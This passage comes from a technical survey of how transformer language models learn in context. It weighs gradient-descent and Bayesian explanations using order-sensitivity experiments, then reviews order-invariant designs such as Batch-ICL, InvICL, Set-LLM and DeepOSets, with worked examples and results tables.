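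To measure the effect of example order, Shen and colleagues gave LLaMA-7B eight examples from AGNews, a set of news articles sorted by topic, in ten random orders. They computed how much the probability of each token in the vocabulary varied across the orders, then added up the results. Prompting was much more sensitive to order than fine-tuning on the same examples in the same orders.

The order argument rules out batch gradient descent, but not forms of gradient descent that depend on the order of the examples. One such form is online gradient descent, which the construction approaches under a causal mask. Another is the fine-tuning that Dai and colleagues used for comparison, which takes one step per example.

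Shen and colleagues anticipated this reply and tested stochastic gradient descent, which takes a step after each small batch, and Adam, a variant that adapts its step sizes. Both were still much less sensitive to order than prompting, and experiments with Qwen-7B and GPT-J showed the same pattern. But these runs made 200 passes over the eight examples, with measurements every 20 passes, whereas Dai and colleagues made only one pass. The sensitivity in Shen and colleagues' runs shrank as training went on.

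Sensitivity to order also depends on the learning rate. With the regression examples (1, 2) and (2, 3), reordering changes the weight after one pass by 0.02 at a learning rate of 0.1 and by 0.5 at a rate of 0.5. Shen and colleagues tried four rates, from 0.00001 to 0.0005. Their results are evidence against the idea that in-context learning works like long fine-tuning at ordinary rates, but a single pass with large steps could still be as sensitive to order as in-context learning is.

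They also compared predictions after prompting with predictions after fine-tuning, on four classification tasks with up to eight examples. They fine-tuned either the whole model or only the value matrix of one layer, since they couldn't search every possible hidden model. The ten most probable tokens overlapped less between fine-tuning and prompting than between two prompts with the same examples in different orders. Fine-tuning also needed far more data. On AGNews it reached 42% accuracy with eight examples and 69% with 512.

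The low overlap doesn't show much about whether prompting resembles fine-tuning, because Shen and colleagues also found little overlap between most pairs of fine-tuned models when they compared different learning rates and stages of training. The difference in the amount of data needed is stronger evidence against a resemblance. It suggests, as they propose, that the prompt mostly helps the model recognise a task it already knows.

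### Any context can be written as a weight change

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, revived the idea of hidden weight updates in a form that needs no linear attention. Let $a$ be the attention output for the query alone, $a_C$ the output with the context, and $W$ the first matrix of the feed-forward part that follows. Define

$$\Delta W = \frac{W(a_C - a)\,a^\top}{\|a\|^2}$$

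Then $(W + \Delta W)\,a = W a_C$, because $a^\top a / \|a\|^2 = 1$. The network with changed weights and no context gives the same output as the original network with the context. For example, if $W = (2, 1)$, $a = (1, 0)$ and $a_C = (1, 1)$, the context raises the output from 2 to 3. The formula gives $\Delta W = (1, 0)$, and the new matrix $(3, 1)$ also maps $a$ to 3.

The change has rank one, meaning it is the product of one column and one row. It has the smallest sum of squared entries of any matrix that matches $W a_C$ in this way. Dherin and colleagues extend the result to many layers with residual connections, where a bias vector also changes. In a 10-layer transformer, the outputs with the real context and with the changed weights agreed to about one part in a million.

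The identity doesn't show that the model learns. It holds for any context, including one without examples, and for any weights, including untrained ones. It also holds if a recurrent network replaces attention. $\Delta W$ depends on the order of the examples whenever the attention output does, so the identity is compatible with any amount of order sensitivity.

As tokens arrive one by one, $W$ changes, and Dherin and colleagues also describe these changes as gradient descent on a loss that differs at each step. They acknowledge that this form is a matter of algebra. Any sequence can be written this way. For example, 3, 5, 4 are the successive values of $w$ under gradient descent with a learning rate of 1, first on the loss $-2w$ and then on the loss $w$.

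Their experiments on regression are more informative. Ordinary fine-tuning produces one set of weights for all queries, whereas $\Delta W$ differs for each query. Dherin and colleagues looked for a single weight change that would replace a given prompt in a one-layer transformer, fitting it to as many as 100 queries. As they used more queries, the predictions it gave on new ones approached the model's predictions with the prompt. In another test, the changes $\Delta W$ pointed in much the same direction as the updates from stochastic gradient descent on the same examples and reduced the error in a similar way. However, all these transformers were trained on regression, so the results support the weaker claim but don't settle the question for language models.

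### The Bayesian account and its hidden concept

The survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023) traces the Bayesian account to *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021). That paper suggests that a language model learns to infer what kind of document it is reading because this helps it predict the next word. If a prompt contains "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", the examples share the pattern of short biographies, so the model should continue "Marie Curie was" with "Polish".

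In their model, each training document has a hidden concept $\theta$, which sets the transition probabilities of a hidden Markov model. The prediction for a prompt averages over concepts:

$$p(y \mid \text{prompt}) = \int p(y \mid \theta, \text{prompt})\; p(\theta \mid \text{prompt})\, d\theta$$

Prompts don't look like documents, which makes the concept harder to infer. A biography usually goes from a name to a nationality to an occupation, but a prompt jumps from one person's nationality, "German", to another person's name, "Mahatma Gandhi". Xie and colleagues prove that the model's most probable label still becomes the correct one as examples are added, provided that each example gives more evidence about the concept than these unnatural jumps obscure. The theorem assumes that the model has learned the distribution of its training documents exactly.

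Such documents aren't exchangeable, so order sensitivity doesn't count against this version of the account. When Xie and colleagues trained small models on artificial documents like these, the models' predictions depended on the order of the examples. The experiment doesn't show whether this dependence came from the Bayes predictor itself or from the models' imperfect imitation of it. LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text step by step, also learned in context from these documents, so on this account the ability comes more from the data than from pooling.

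### A test of coherence

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested the version of the Bayesian account that assumes exchangeable data. They imagine a headache drug trial that has results for 50 of its 100 patients. A company asks a language model to invent the other 50 results, one after another, and uses them to decide whether to continue the trial. Invented results contain no new evidence, so on average they shouldn't change the forecast for any patient.

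Statisticians call this the martingale property. For example, after a coin with an unknown bias lands heads twice and tails once, the Bayes predictor gives heads a probability of 3/5. If it generates the next toss itself, it gets heads with probability 3/5, which raises the forecast to 4/6, and tails with probability 2/5, which lowers it to 3/6. The average forecast is still 3/5 × 4/6 + 2/5 × 3/6 = 3/5. Every exchangeable model has this property, so a model that lacks it can't be Bayesian for exchangeable data.

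Falck and colleagues had Llama 2, Mistral and several GPT models continue sequences of simulated data. After 50 coin tosses, continuations of 25 tosses mostly stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian model, except for GPT-4 with two of the three coins. Continuations of 100 tosses left that range more often. With numbers from a normal distribution, every model but GPT-3.5 clearly failed. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on invented medical records written as text. Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning in these models isn't Bayesian.

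Falck and colleagues recognise that the longest continuations are the least informative. If a model has a 1% chance of making an error at each step, 22% of 25-step continuations and 63% of 100-step continuations will contain an error. The failures on shorter continuations are harder to dismiss. They rule out exact Bayesian inference that treats the data as exchangeable, but a Bayesian model of ordinary documents, like the one Xie and colleagues describe, would generally fail this test too.

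The failures matter when people use models to simulate populations. Madden (2025), in *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents*, warns that if a model generates survey respondents one after another, with each added to the context for the next, the results can depend on the respondents' order.

### What order sensitivity costs in bits

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that language models aren't exactly Bayesian and ask how much worse their predictions are as a result. They use log loss, which charges a model $-\log_2 p$ bits when something happens to which it gave probability $p$. Let $b$ be the Bayes prediction, $q_g$ the model's prediction for order $g$, and $\bar q$ its average over orders. Write $\mathrm{KL}(b \,\|\, q)$ for the expected number of extra bits that $q$ costs compared with $b$.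 Then

$$\mathbb{E}_g\,\mathrm{KL}(b \,\|\, q_g) = \mathrm{KL}(b \,\|\, \bar q) + J$$

where $J$, which is never negative, is the cost of using a single order instead of the average. This is the counterpart for log loss of the earlier result that averaging over orders removes the variance between them from the squared error. Suppose the Bayes prediction for heads is 0.5 and the model gives 0.6 with one order and 0.4 with the other. The average is exactly right, so order accounts for the whole cost of 0.029 bits.

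Chlon and colleagues gave two Qwen2.5 models sequences of 256 random symbols. Compared with the Bayes predictor, the 7-billion-weight model lost 0.020 bits per prediction on coin tosses and 0.039 on a choice among four symbols. The 14-billion-weight model lost 0.011 and 0.022. When predictions for coin tosses were averaged over different orders of the symbols, their distance from the Bayes predictor was only 0.0022 bits for the smaller model and 0.0010 for the larger. These last figures measure the divergence in the opposite direction, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that most of the small loss came from the order of the symbols. The models are "Bayesian in expectation" in the sense that their average prediction over orders is close to the Bayes prediction, while their prediction for any single order is further away.

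With 256 observations, however, almost any reasonable method gives nearly the same answer, so Chlon and colleagues also compared the averaged predictions with plain observed frequencies on shorter sequences. After four symbols from an alphabet of four, the smaller model was 0.76 bits closer to the Bayes predictor than plain frequencies were. But plain frequencies are easy to beat, because they assign zero probability to any symbol that hasn't appeared yet. When the comparison was instead with adding one to every count, which is the Bayes predictor for a uniform prior, the difference was only about 0.01 bits and in some cases was reversed. The models evidently smooth their counts, but this doesn't show that they reason about a prior.

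Averaging over orders lowers the loss more for some tasks and models than for others. On 1,200 questions from the exam benchmark MMLU, averaging over 16 orders lowered Qwen2.5-7B's loss by only 0.003 bits, with no significant change in accuracy. When the models answered questions from a set of retrieved passages, averaging over the order of the passages lowered the loss by 0.15 bits per token for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.014 for Llama-3.1-8B.

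To find the source of the sensitivity to order, Chlon and colleagues restarted the position numbers at the beginning of each example, without changing Qwen2.5-7B's weights. This reduced the variance between orders by a factor of 21 on coin tosses, though the loss rose slightly. The same change raised the loss more than fivefold on a task where the first example had a special meaning, because the model needed the positions.

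Chlon and colleagues also trained small transformers from scratch. The predictions changed with the order when the networks used any of four kinds of positional encoding, but without encodings they were the same for every order, up to rounding error. They conclude that the encodings cause the order dependence, not the architecture. But the way these networks pool their tokens guarantees order invariance without encodings, so the experiment couldn't detect the separate effect of the causal mask. The experiment with restarted positions is better evidence that encodings matter in a real language model.

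### Evidence that could separate the accounts

Both accounts can be right, because Bayesian inference specifies which predictions are best and gradient descent is a way to compute predictions. A single layer of linear attention trained on regression takes a gradient step because that is the closest it can get to the Bayes predictor. So a close match with one account is evidence against the other only where their predictions differ.

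Gradient descent and Bayesian inference differ in how their predictions change as evidence accumulates. After two heads in three coin tosses, Bayesian inference with a uniform prior gives the next toss a 0.60 probability of heads. One gradient step on the log-odds of heads, starting at even odds, can match this with the right learning rate. After 20 heads in 30 tosses, the Bayesian prediction rises to 0.66. A gradient step with the same learning rate gives 0.60 if it averages the gradients over the examples, and 0.98 if it sums them. More steps or a flexible learning rate could make the predictions match, so the comparison is informative only if researchers fix these choices in advance.

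The prior can also be tested. *AutoElicit* (2024) describes experiments that approximate the internal model behind a language model's predictions and check whether its predictions before and after the examples fit a Bayesian update. A good fit to the examples alone is weaker evidence, since many sets of predictions can be explained by choosing a suitable prior.

Evidence from inside the network can also fit both accounts. Chlon and colleagues could read the number of heads and the number of tosses from Qwen2.5-7B's activations. When they copied a small part of the activations from one sequence into another with different counts, the prediction moved about 88% of the way towards that of the first sequence, while copying random parts had almost no effect. The model therefore uses this information, but the Bayes predictor and a gradient step both need exactly these two counts. A better test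 would look for residuals, which measure how far off the current prediction is for each example. A network that takes several gradient steps should store these residuals, and changing one should shift the later prediction for the query in proportion to how similar that example is to the query.

Order sensitivity could help too, if researchers measured which swaps matter instead of only how much predictions vary. In online gradient descent for linear regression, swapping two neighbouring examples with inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ and residuals $r_1$ and $r_2$ changes the regression weights by

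$$\eta^2\,(x_1^\top x_2)\,(r_1 x_2 - r_2 x_1)$$

at that point in the sequence. The change is zero when the inputs are at right angles, because neither step then affects the other example's residual. If positional encodings cause the sensitivity by giving late examples more weight, swapping such a pair can still change the prediction.

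## Does building order invariance into a model improve it?

On exchangeable data, averaging a predictor over all orders of its examples can't raise its expected squared error. This doesn't guarantee that a network redesigned to ignore order will do as well as the original, because the new network learns different weights and so isn't an average of the original. Many invariant designs have done worse than ordinary prompting with a causal mask, since each gives up something useful to become invariant.

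### The masks that symmetry allows

A language model depends on order through its positional encodings and its causal mask, so an invariant design has to change both. The encodings are easier to change. Fang and colleagues restart the position numbers at each example and begin the query's numbering just after the last position of the longest example.

If we treat each example as a single unit, the attention mask is a table whose entries allow or block attention from one example to another. Reordering the examples must leave this table unchanged, so the diagonal entries must all be equal, and so must the off-diagonal entries. Apart from a table that blocks everything, only three masks qualify: each example can attend to all the examples, only to itself, or only to the others.

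Fang and colleagues add two requirements. The first is that the network must not have access to an example's label when predicting it. A causal model meets this requirement automatically, so a training prompt with 40 examples gives it 40 labels to learn from. With full attention, the network can copy those labels, so only the query's label is a useful target. Harutyunyan, Darbinyan and colleagues (2024) report in *In-context Learning in Presence of Spurious Correlations* that computing the loss only on the final query makes learning slower and less data-efficient.

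The second requirement is that the examples inform one another, as they partly do under a causal mask. No symmetric mask meets both requirements. If two examples attend to each other, a label can pass from one to the other in one layer and return in the next. The only symmetric mask that prevents this has each example attend only to itself, so the examples can't inform one another.

### Encoding each example separately

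*Parallel Context Windows for Large Language Models* (2022) introduced separate encoding to fit in more examples than a model's context allows. The model processes several windows of text independently, and the query attends to all of them. Using three windows raised average accuracy on tasks with more than six classes by 6.7 to 8.7 points across five models. This gain is not evidence that symmetry helps, because three windows hold more examples than one, and order still matters within any window that holds more than one example. *Revisiting Parallel Context Windows* (2023) reports that the method harms chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps.

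Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2024), in *Batch-ICL*, combine the examples later. They liken a causal prompt to training on one example at a time, and replace it with something closer to a batch:

1. The model processes several short prompts, each with one example and the query.
2. At a chosen layer, the method averages the attention outputs at the last token of these prompts.
3. The model processes the query alone, with this average in place of its own output at that layer.

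They tested it on two Llama 2 models, using validation data to choose the layer for each task. "Selected order" in the table is the method of Lu and colleagues, which searches for a good order of the examples.

| Task | 7B, ordinary prompt | 7B, Batch-ICL | 7B, selected order | 13B, ordinary prompt | 13B, Batch-ICL | 13B, selected order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 54.9 | 58.7 | 56.4 | 63.8 | 69.7 | 67.7 |
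| RTE | 53.0 | 65.2 | 53.9 | 78.1 | 79.2 | 80.5 |
| QNLI | 50.7 | 52.4 | 51.3 | 51.1 | 56.7 | 56.2 |
| AGNews | 28.7 | 29.3 | 30.2 | 30.5 | 31.4 | 32.1 |
| MRPC | 40.5 | 66.9 | 38.6 | 52.4 | 56.5 | 63.3 |

Batch-ICL beat the ordinary prompt every time, but the ordinary prompt's accuracy was often close to chance. Random guessing would score about 25% on AGNews, which has four classes, and 50% on the other tasks, which have two. The largest gain, on MRPC, is the least convincing because about two thirds of the sentence pairs in MRPC are paraphrases. A model that always answered "yes" would score about as well as the 7B model did with Batch-ICL.

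Batch-ICL's short prompts do save computation. If inputs and labels are equally long, attention over four examples and a query takes 37 units of work, compared with 81 in a single prompt. On AGNews with four examples, the measured time fell from 697 to 513 seconds.

### Leave-one-out encodings

Fang and colleagues get around the limit on masks by listing the examples twice. Their design, InvICL, works like this:

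1. In the first copy, each example attends only to itself.
2. In the second copy, each example attends to itself and to the first copies of all the *other* examples. Its own first copy, which contains its label, stays hidden.
3. The query attends to the second copies.

Each example now carries information from all the others, but its own label can't leak back to it. This needs only one pass through the network, which took 22.0 milliseconds on GPT-2 Large, compared with 21.9 for a causal prompt. However, the second copy takes up room that could have held more examples.

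The earlier regression problem, with the examples (1, 2) and (2, 3) and $\eta/n = 0.05$, shows what the second copy adds. In the leave-one-out version, the examples first correct each other's labels. The label 2 becomes 2 − 0.05 × 2 × 3 = 1.7, and the label 3 becomes 3 − 0.05 × 2 × 2 = 2.8. The query then gets 0.05 × (1.7 × 1 + 2.8 × 2) = 0.365. Repeating the update rule that Fang and colleagues derive gives the last column below:

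| Layers | Full attention | Examples encoded separately | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.365 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.646 |
| 3 | 0.925 | 1.2 | 0.862 |
| Limit | 1.6 | none | 1.587 |

In the analysis, when examples are encoded separately, their residuals never change, so every layer repeats the first step and the weight grows past the least-squares solution of 1.6. Under the leave-one-out rule, the weight settles close to that solution but not exactly on it.

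Among 12-layer transformers trained on 20-dimensional regression with 40 examples per prompt, InvICL learned fastest. It also had the lowest error on prompts longer than those in training, followed in order by the causal network, full attention, and separate encoding. On decision trees, the causal network did better with few examples and InvICL with many.

For language, they fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on prompts with eight examples and tested it on other tasks. Fine-tuning matters here because the model had learned to read text through a causal mask. These are the average scores over seven combinations of training and test tasks:

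| Design | All test tasks | Test tasks in new domains |
|---|---|---|
| Causal prompt | 41.9 | 43.6 |
| Full attention | 39.4 | 40.1 |
| Parallel windows, one example each | 38.1 | 42.0 |
| Batch-ICL | 30.7 | 29.3 |
| InvICL | 42.4 | 48.4 |

The older invariant designs all did worse than the causal prompt on average. The comparison puts Batch-ICL at a disadvantage, because Fang and colleagues used the 15th layer for every task instead of choosing a layer for each task.

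InvICL's lead over the causal prompt was half a point across all tasks, which is within the variation between runs. In new domains the lead was 4.8 points, but two of the seven combinations accounted for nearly three quarters of it. The lead in new domains was also smaller with larger models, at 0.6 points with GPT-Neo (2.7 billion weights) and 1.9 with Pythia (2.8 billion).

It's unclear whether the gain comes from exact symmetry. In one of the seven combinations, Fang and colleagues added the two changes to the causal model separately. The new mask alone raised the score from 43.4 to 44.8, although reordering the examples still changed 10% of the predictions. Restarting the positions as well removed the remaining sensitivity to order but added only 0.3 points. Restarting the positions without the new mask lowered the score to 38.4. Most of the gain may therefore come from letting every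 example draw on all the others. Simply repeating the examples in a causal prompt raised the score only to 43.8.

The lack of training labels also cannot explain why full attention did badly on these tasks, because every design learned only from the query's label during fine-tuning. Full attention probably did badly partly because the models had been pretrained with a causal mask. When Ding and colleagues pretrained T5 models with each mask, full attention did better than the causal mask. Restarted positions may also have contributed, since they can hide which label belongs to which input.

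### Answer options as a set

Egressy and Stühmer (2025) point out in *Set-LLM* that full attention with restarted positions brings back the pairing problem of the translation prompt. If two of the facts are "Paris is great" and "London is awful", swapping *great* and *awful* gives the network the same tokens with the same position numbers.

They solve this by blocking attention between members of the same set. They apply the method to the options in multiple-choice questions, and remove the option numbers because numbering would impose an order. Every option starts from the same position, and the text outside the set keeps its ordinary positions. Information can still pass between options indirectly, since the options attend to the question and the question attends to them.

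The design also needs fine-tuning. Egressy and Stühmer adapted five models with 1 to 8 billion weights on four benchmarks. They report that the adapted models match or beat the originals when the options come in random order, and do much better when a question counts as correct only if the model is right in every order tried. Part of that second advantage follows from the design, because an invariant model gives the same answer in every order. On real hardware, rounding can break this invariance, so keeping it requires higher numerical precision.

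### Averaging predictions over orders

Averaging over orders needs no new mask or training, only more runs of the model. A majority vote over every order of the options takes 24 runs for four options and 120 for five.

Averaging predictions over a random sample of orders is usually enough. If the predictions for a prompt have variance $v$ across orders, the expected squared error of a single random order is $v$ higher than that of the full average, and the error of the mean of $L$ random orders is $v/L$ higher. Four orders therefore give three quarters of the possible benefit, and ten give nine tenths. When $v$ is small, averaging helps little. On the exam questions that Chlon and colleagues tested, averaging over 16 orders barely changed the loss.

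In *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning*, Jayasekera, Si and colleagues (2025) also average predictions, but to separate uncertainty due to noisy data from uncertainty due to having too few examples. Their method assumes that the model behaves like a Bayes predictor for exchangeable data, so they average over several shuffles of the examples. The number of shuffles depends mainly on the computing budget.

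The method adds an imagined example to the prompt and measures how much less uncertain the model becomes. A yes-or-no question with 20 candidate examples needs 61 predictions, one for the original prompt and three for each candidate. With ten orders per prediction, that is 610 runs for one question.

On a simple classification problem, shuffling brought the model closer to Bayesian behaviour. Ignoring order doesn't guarantee that behaviour, so Jayasekera and colleagues also discard candidates that shift the average forecast too far.

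### Networks trained from scratch

A network that has never learned to read text has no habits to unlearn, so the architecture can be much simpler. Chiu, Hong and Braga-Neto (2024), in *DeepOSets*, do without attention altogether:

$$\hat y = b_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{p} b_i(h)\, t_i(x_q), \qquad h = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \phi(x_j, y_j)$$

One network turns the pooled average $h$ into $p$ coefficients $b_i$, and another turns the query into $p$ features $t_i$. A second version applies $\phi$ to pairs of examples before pooling. Chiu and colleagues compared both with the 22-million-weight transformer of Garg and colleagues on linear regression. These are the squared errors with six examples. The last column gives the expected error of always answering 0:

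| Dimensions | Noise variance | Transformer | DeepOSets | DeepOSets on pairs | Always 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.0007 | 0.0002 | 0.0027 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 6.69 | 1.11 | 0.96 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.08 | 1.64 | 0.52 | 5 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 1.50 | 1.61 | 0.67 | 5 |
| 5 | 2 | 31.7 | 4.36 | 6.84 | 5 |

In one dimension, plain DeepOSets was more accurate than the transformer, with about 71,000 weights. It trained in 9 minutes, compared with 3 hours for the transformer, and answered a query in 0.087 milliseconds, compared with 7.11. In five dimensions without noise, its error was about 20 times the transformer's. Comparing examples in pairs narrowed this gap, much as letting elements interact before pooling helped the Set Transformer.

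Chiu and colleagues conclude that DeepOSets is more robust to noise. The table does show this, although at the highest noise level DeepOSets was about as good as always answering 0. It isn't clear that the architecture is the reason for the greater robustness. All the networks were trained on exact labels. Least squares is the right method for such labels, but with six examples in five dimensions it greatly magnifies any noise. The transformer may have failed because it learned least squares well. Bai and colleagues' transformer, which was trained on noisy prompts, handled two noise levels.

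They also overstate the difference in speed for repeated queries by assuming that a transformer must process the whole prompt again for each one. Under a causal mask the examples can't attend to the query, so a program can store their key and value vectors and reuse them.

CAMP, the molecular model of Fifty and colleagues, uses attention without position information. It has 100 million weights and predicts whether a molecule acts on a given protein. Its score combines precision and recall into one number and measures the improvement over a random classifier. With 8 molecules of known activity as examples, CAMP scored 0.205 and the best alternative scored 0.174. With 128 examples, prototypical networks, which compare a molecule with class averages, scored higher than CAMP, at 0.290 to 0.273. On a set of 1,513 molecules, CAMP took under 4 minutes and prototypical networks took almost 17.

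The models in those comparisons differ in many ways besides symmetry. A more direct test added positional encodings to CAMP. The training loss fell from 0.337 to 0.318, but the best loss on new tasks rose from 0.575 to 0.582. So the network used the positions to fit its training data more closely, without predicting better on new tasks. The theory predicts this kind of waste when order is irrelevant, though here it raised the loss on new tasks by only about 1%.

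In-context learning doesn't require built-in symmetry, however. Tong and Pehlevan showed in *MLPs Learn In-Context on Regression and Classification Tasks* (2024) that multilayer perceptrons, which are plain feed-forward networks, can also learn in context. These networks have separate weights for each input position, so they have to learn from the training data to treat the first example like the fifth. Their result counts against any claim that in-context learning depends on pooling. Pooling networks still have the practical advantage of accepting prompts of any length, and by the estimates of Lavie and colleagues they should need fewer training sequences to learn symmetric functions.

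### When to enforce symmetry

Enforced symmetry is most useful when the examples are exchangeable and the network can train with the symmetric design from the start. It is also more useful when the training set is small, when prompts are longer than those in training, or when consistency matters in itself, as when a model grades competing answers and shouldn't favour the first one. But symmetry doesn't ensure that the model learns the right algorithm. The set regressor that Naim and colleagues tested was exactly symmetric, yet it failed on large coefficients much as the transformer did.

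The case for building in invariance is weaker for an existing language model. Changing the mask requires fine-tuning, and the accuracy gains so far are mostly small. Choosing a good order can work better than ignoring order. In the Llama 2 tests, the selected order beat Batch-ICL in four of ten comparisons, including by almost 7 points on MRPC with the larger model. GPT-5.2 also did better on geometry with a smooth order of worked solutions than with an abrupt one. An invariant model would give the same answer for both orders, but that answer might not be as good as the one from the smooth order.

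When the order of the examples matters, as with drifting data or a teacher's sequence of lessons, an invariant model loses all of that information. Many prompts have both ordered and unordered parts, such as a conversation that contains a list of interchangeable options. Egressy and Stühmer's design allows for this because the prompt's writer marks which parts are sets, and the rest keeps its order.
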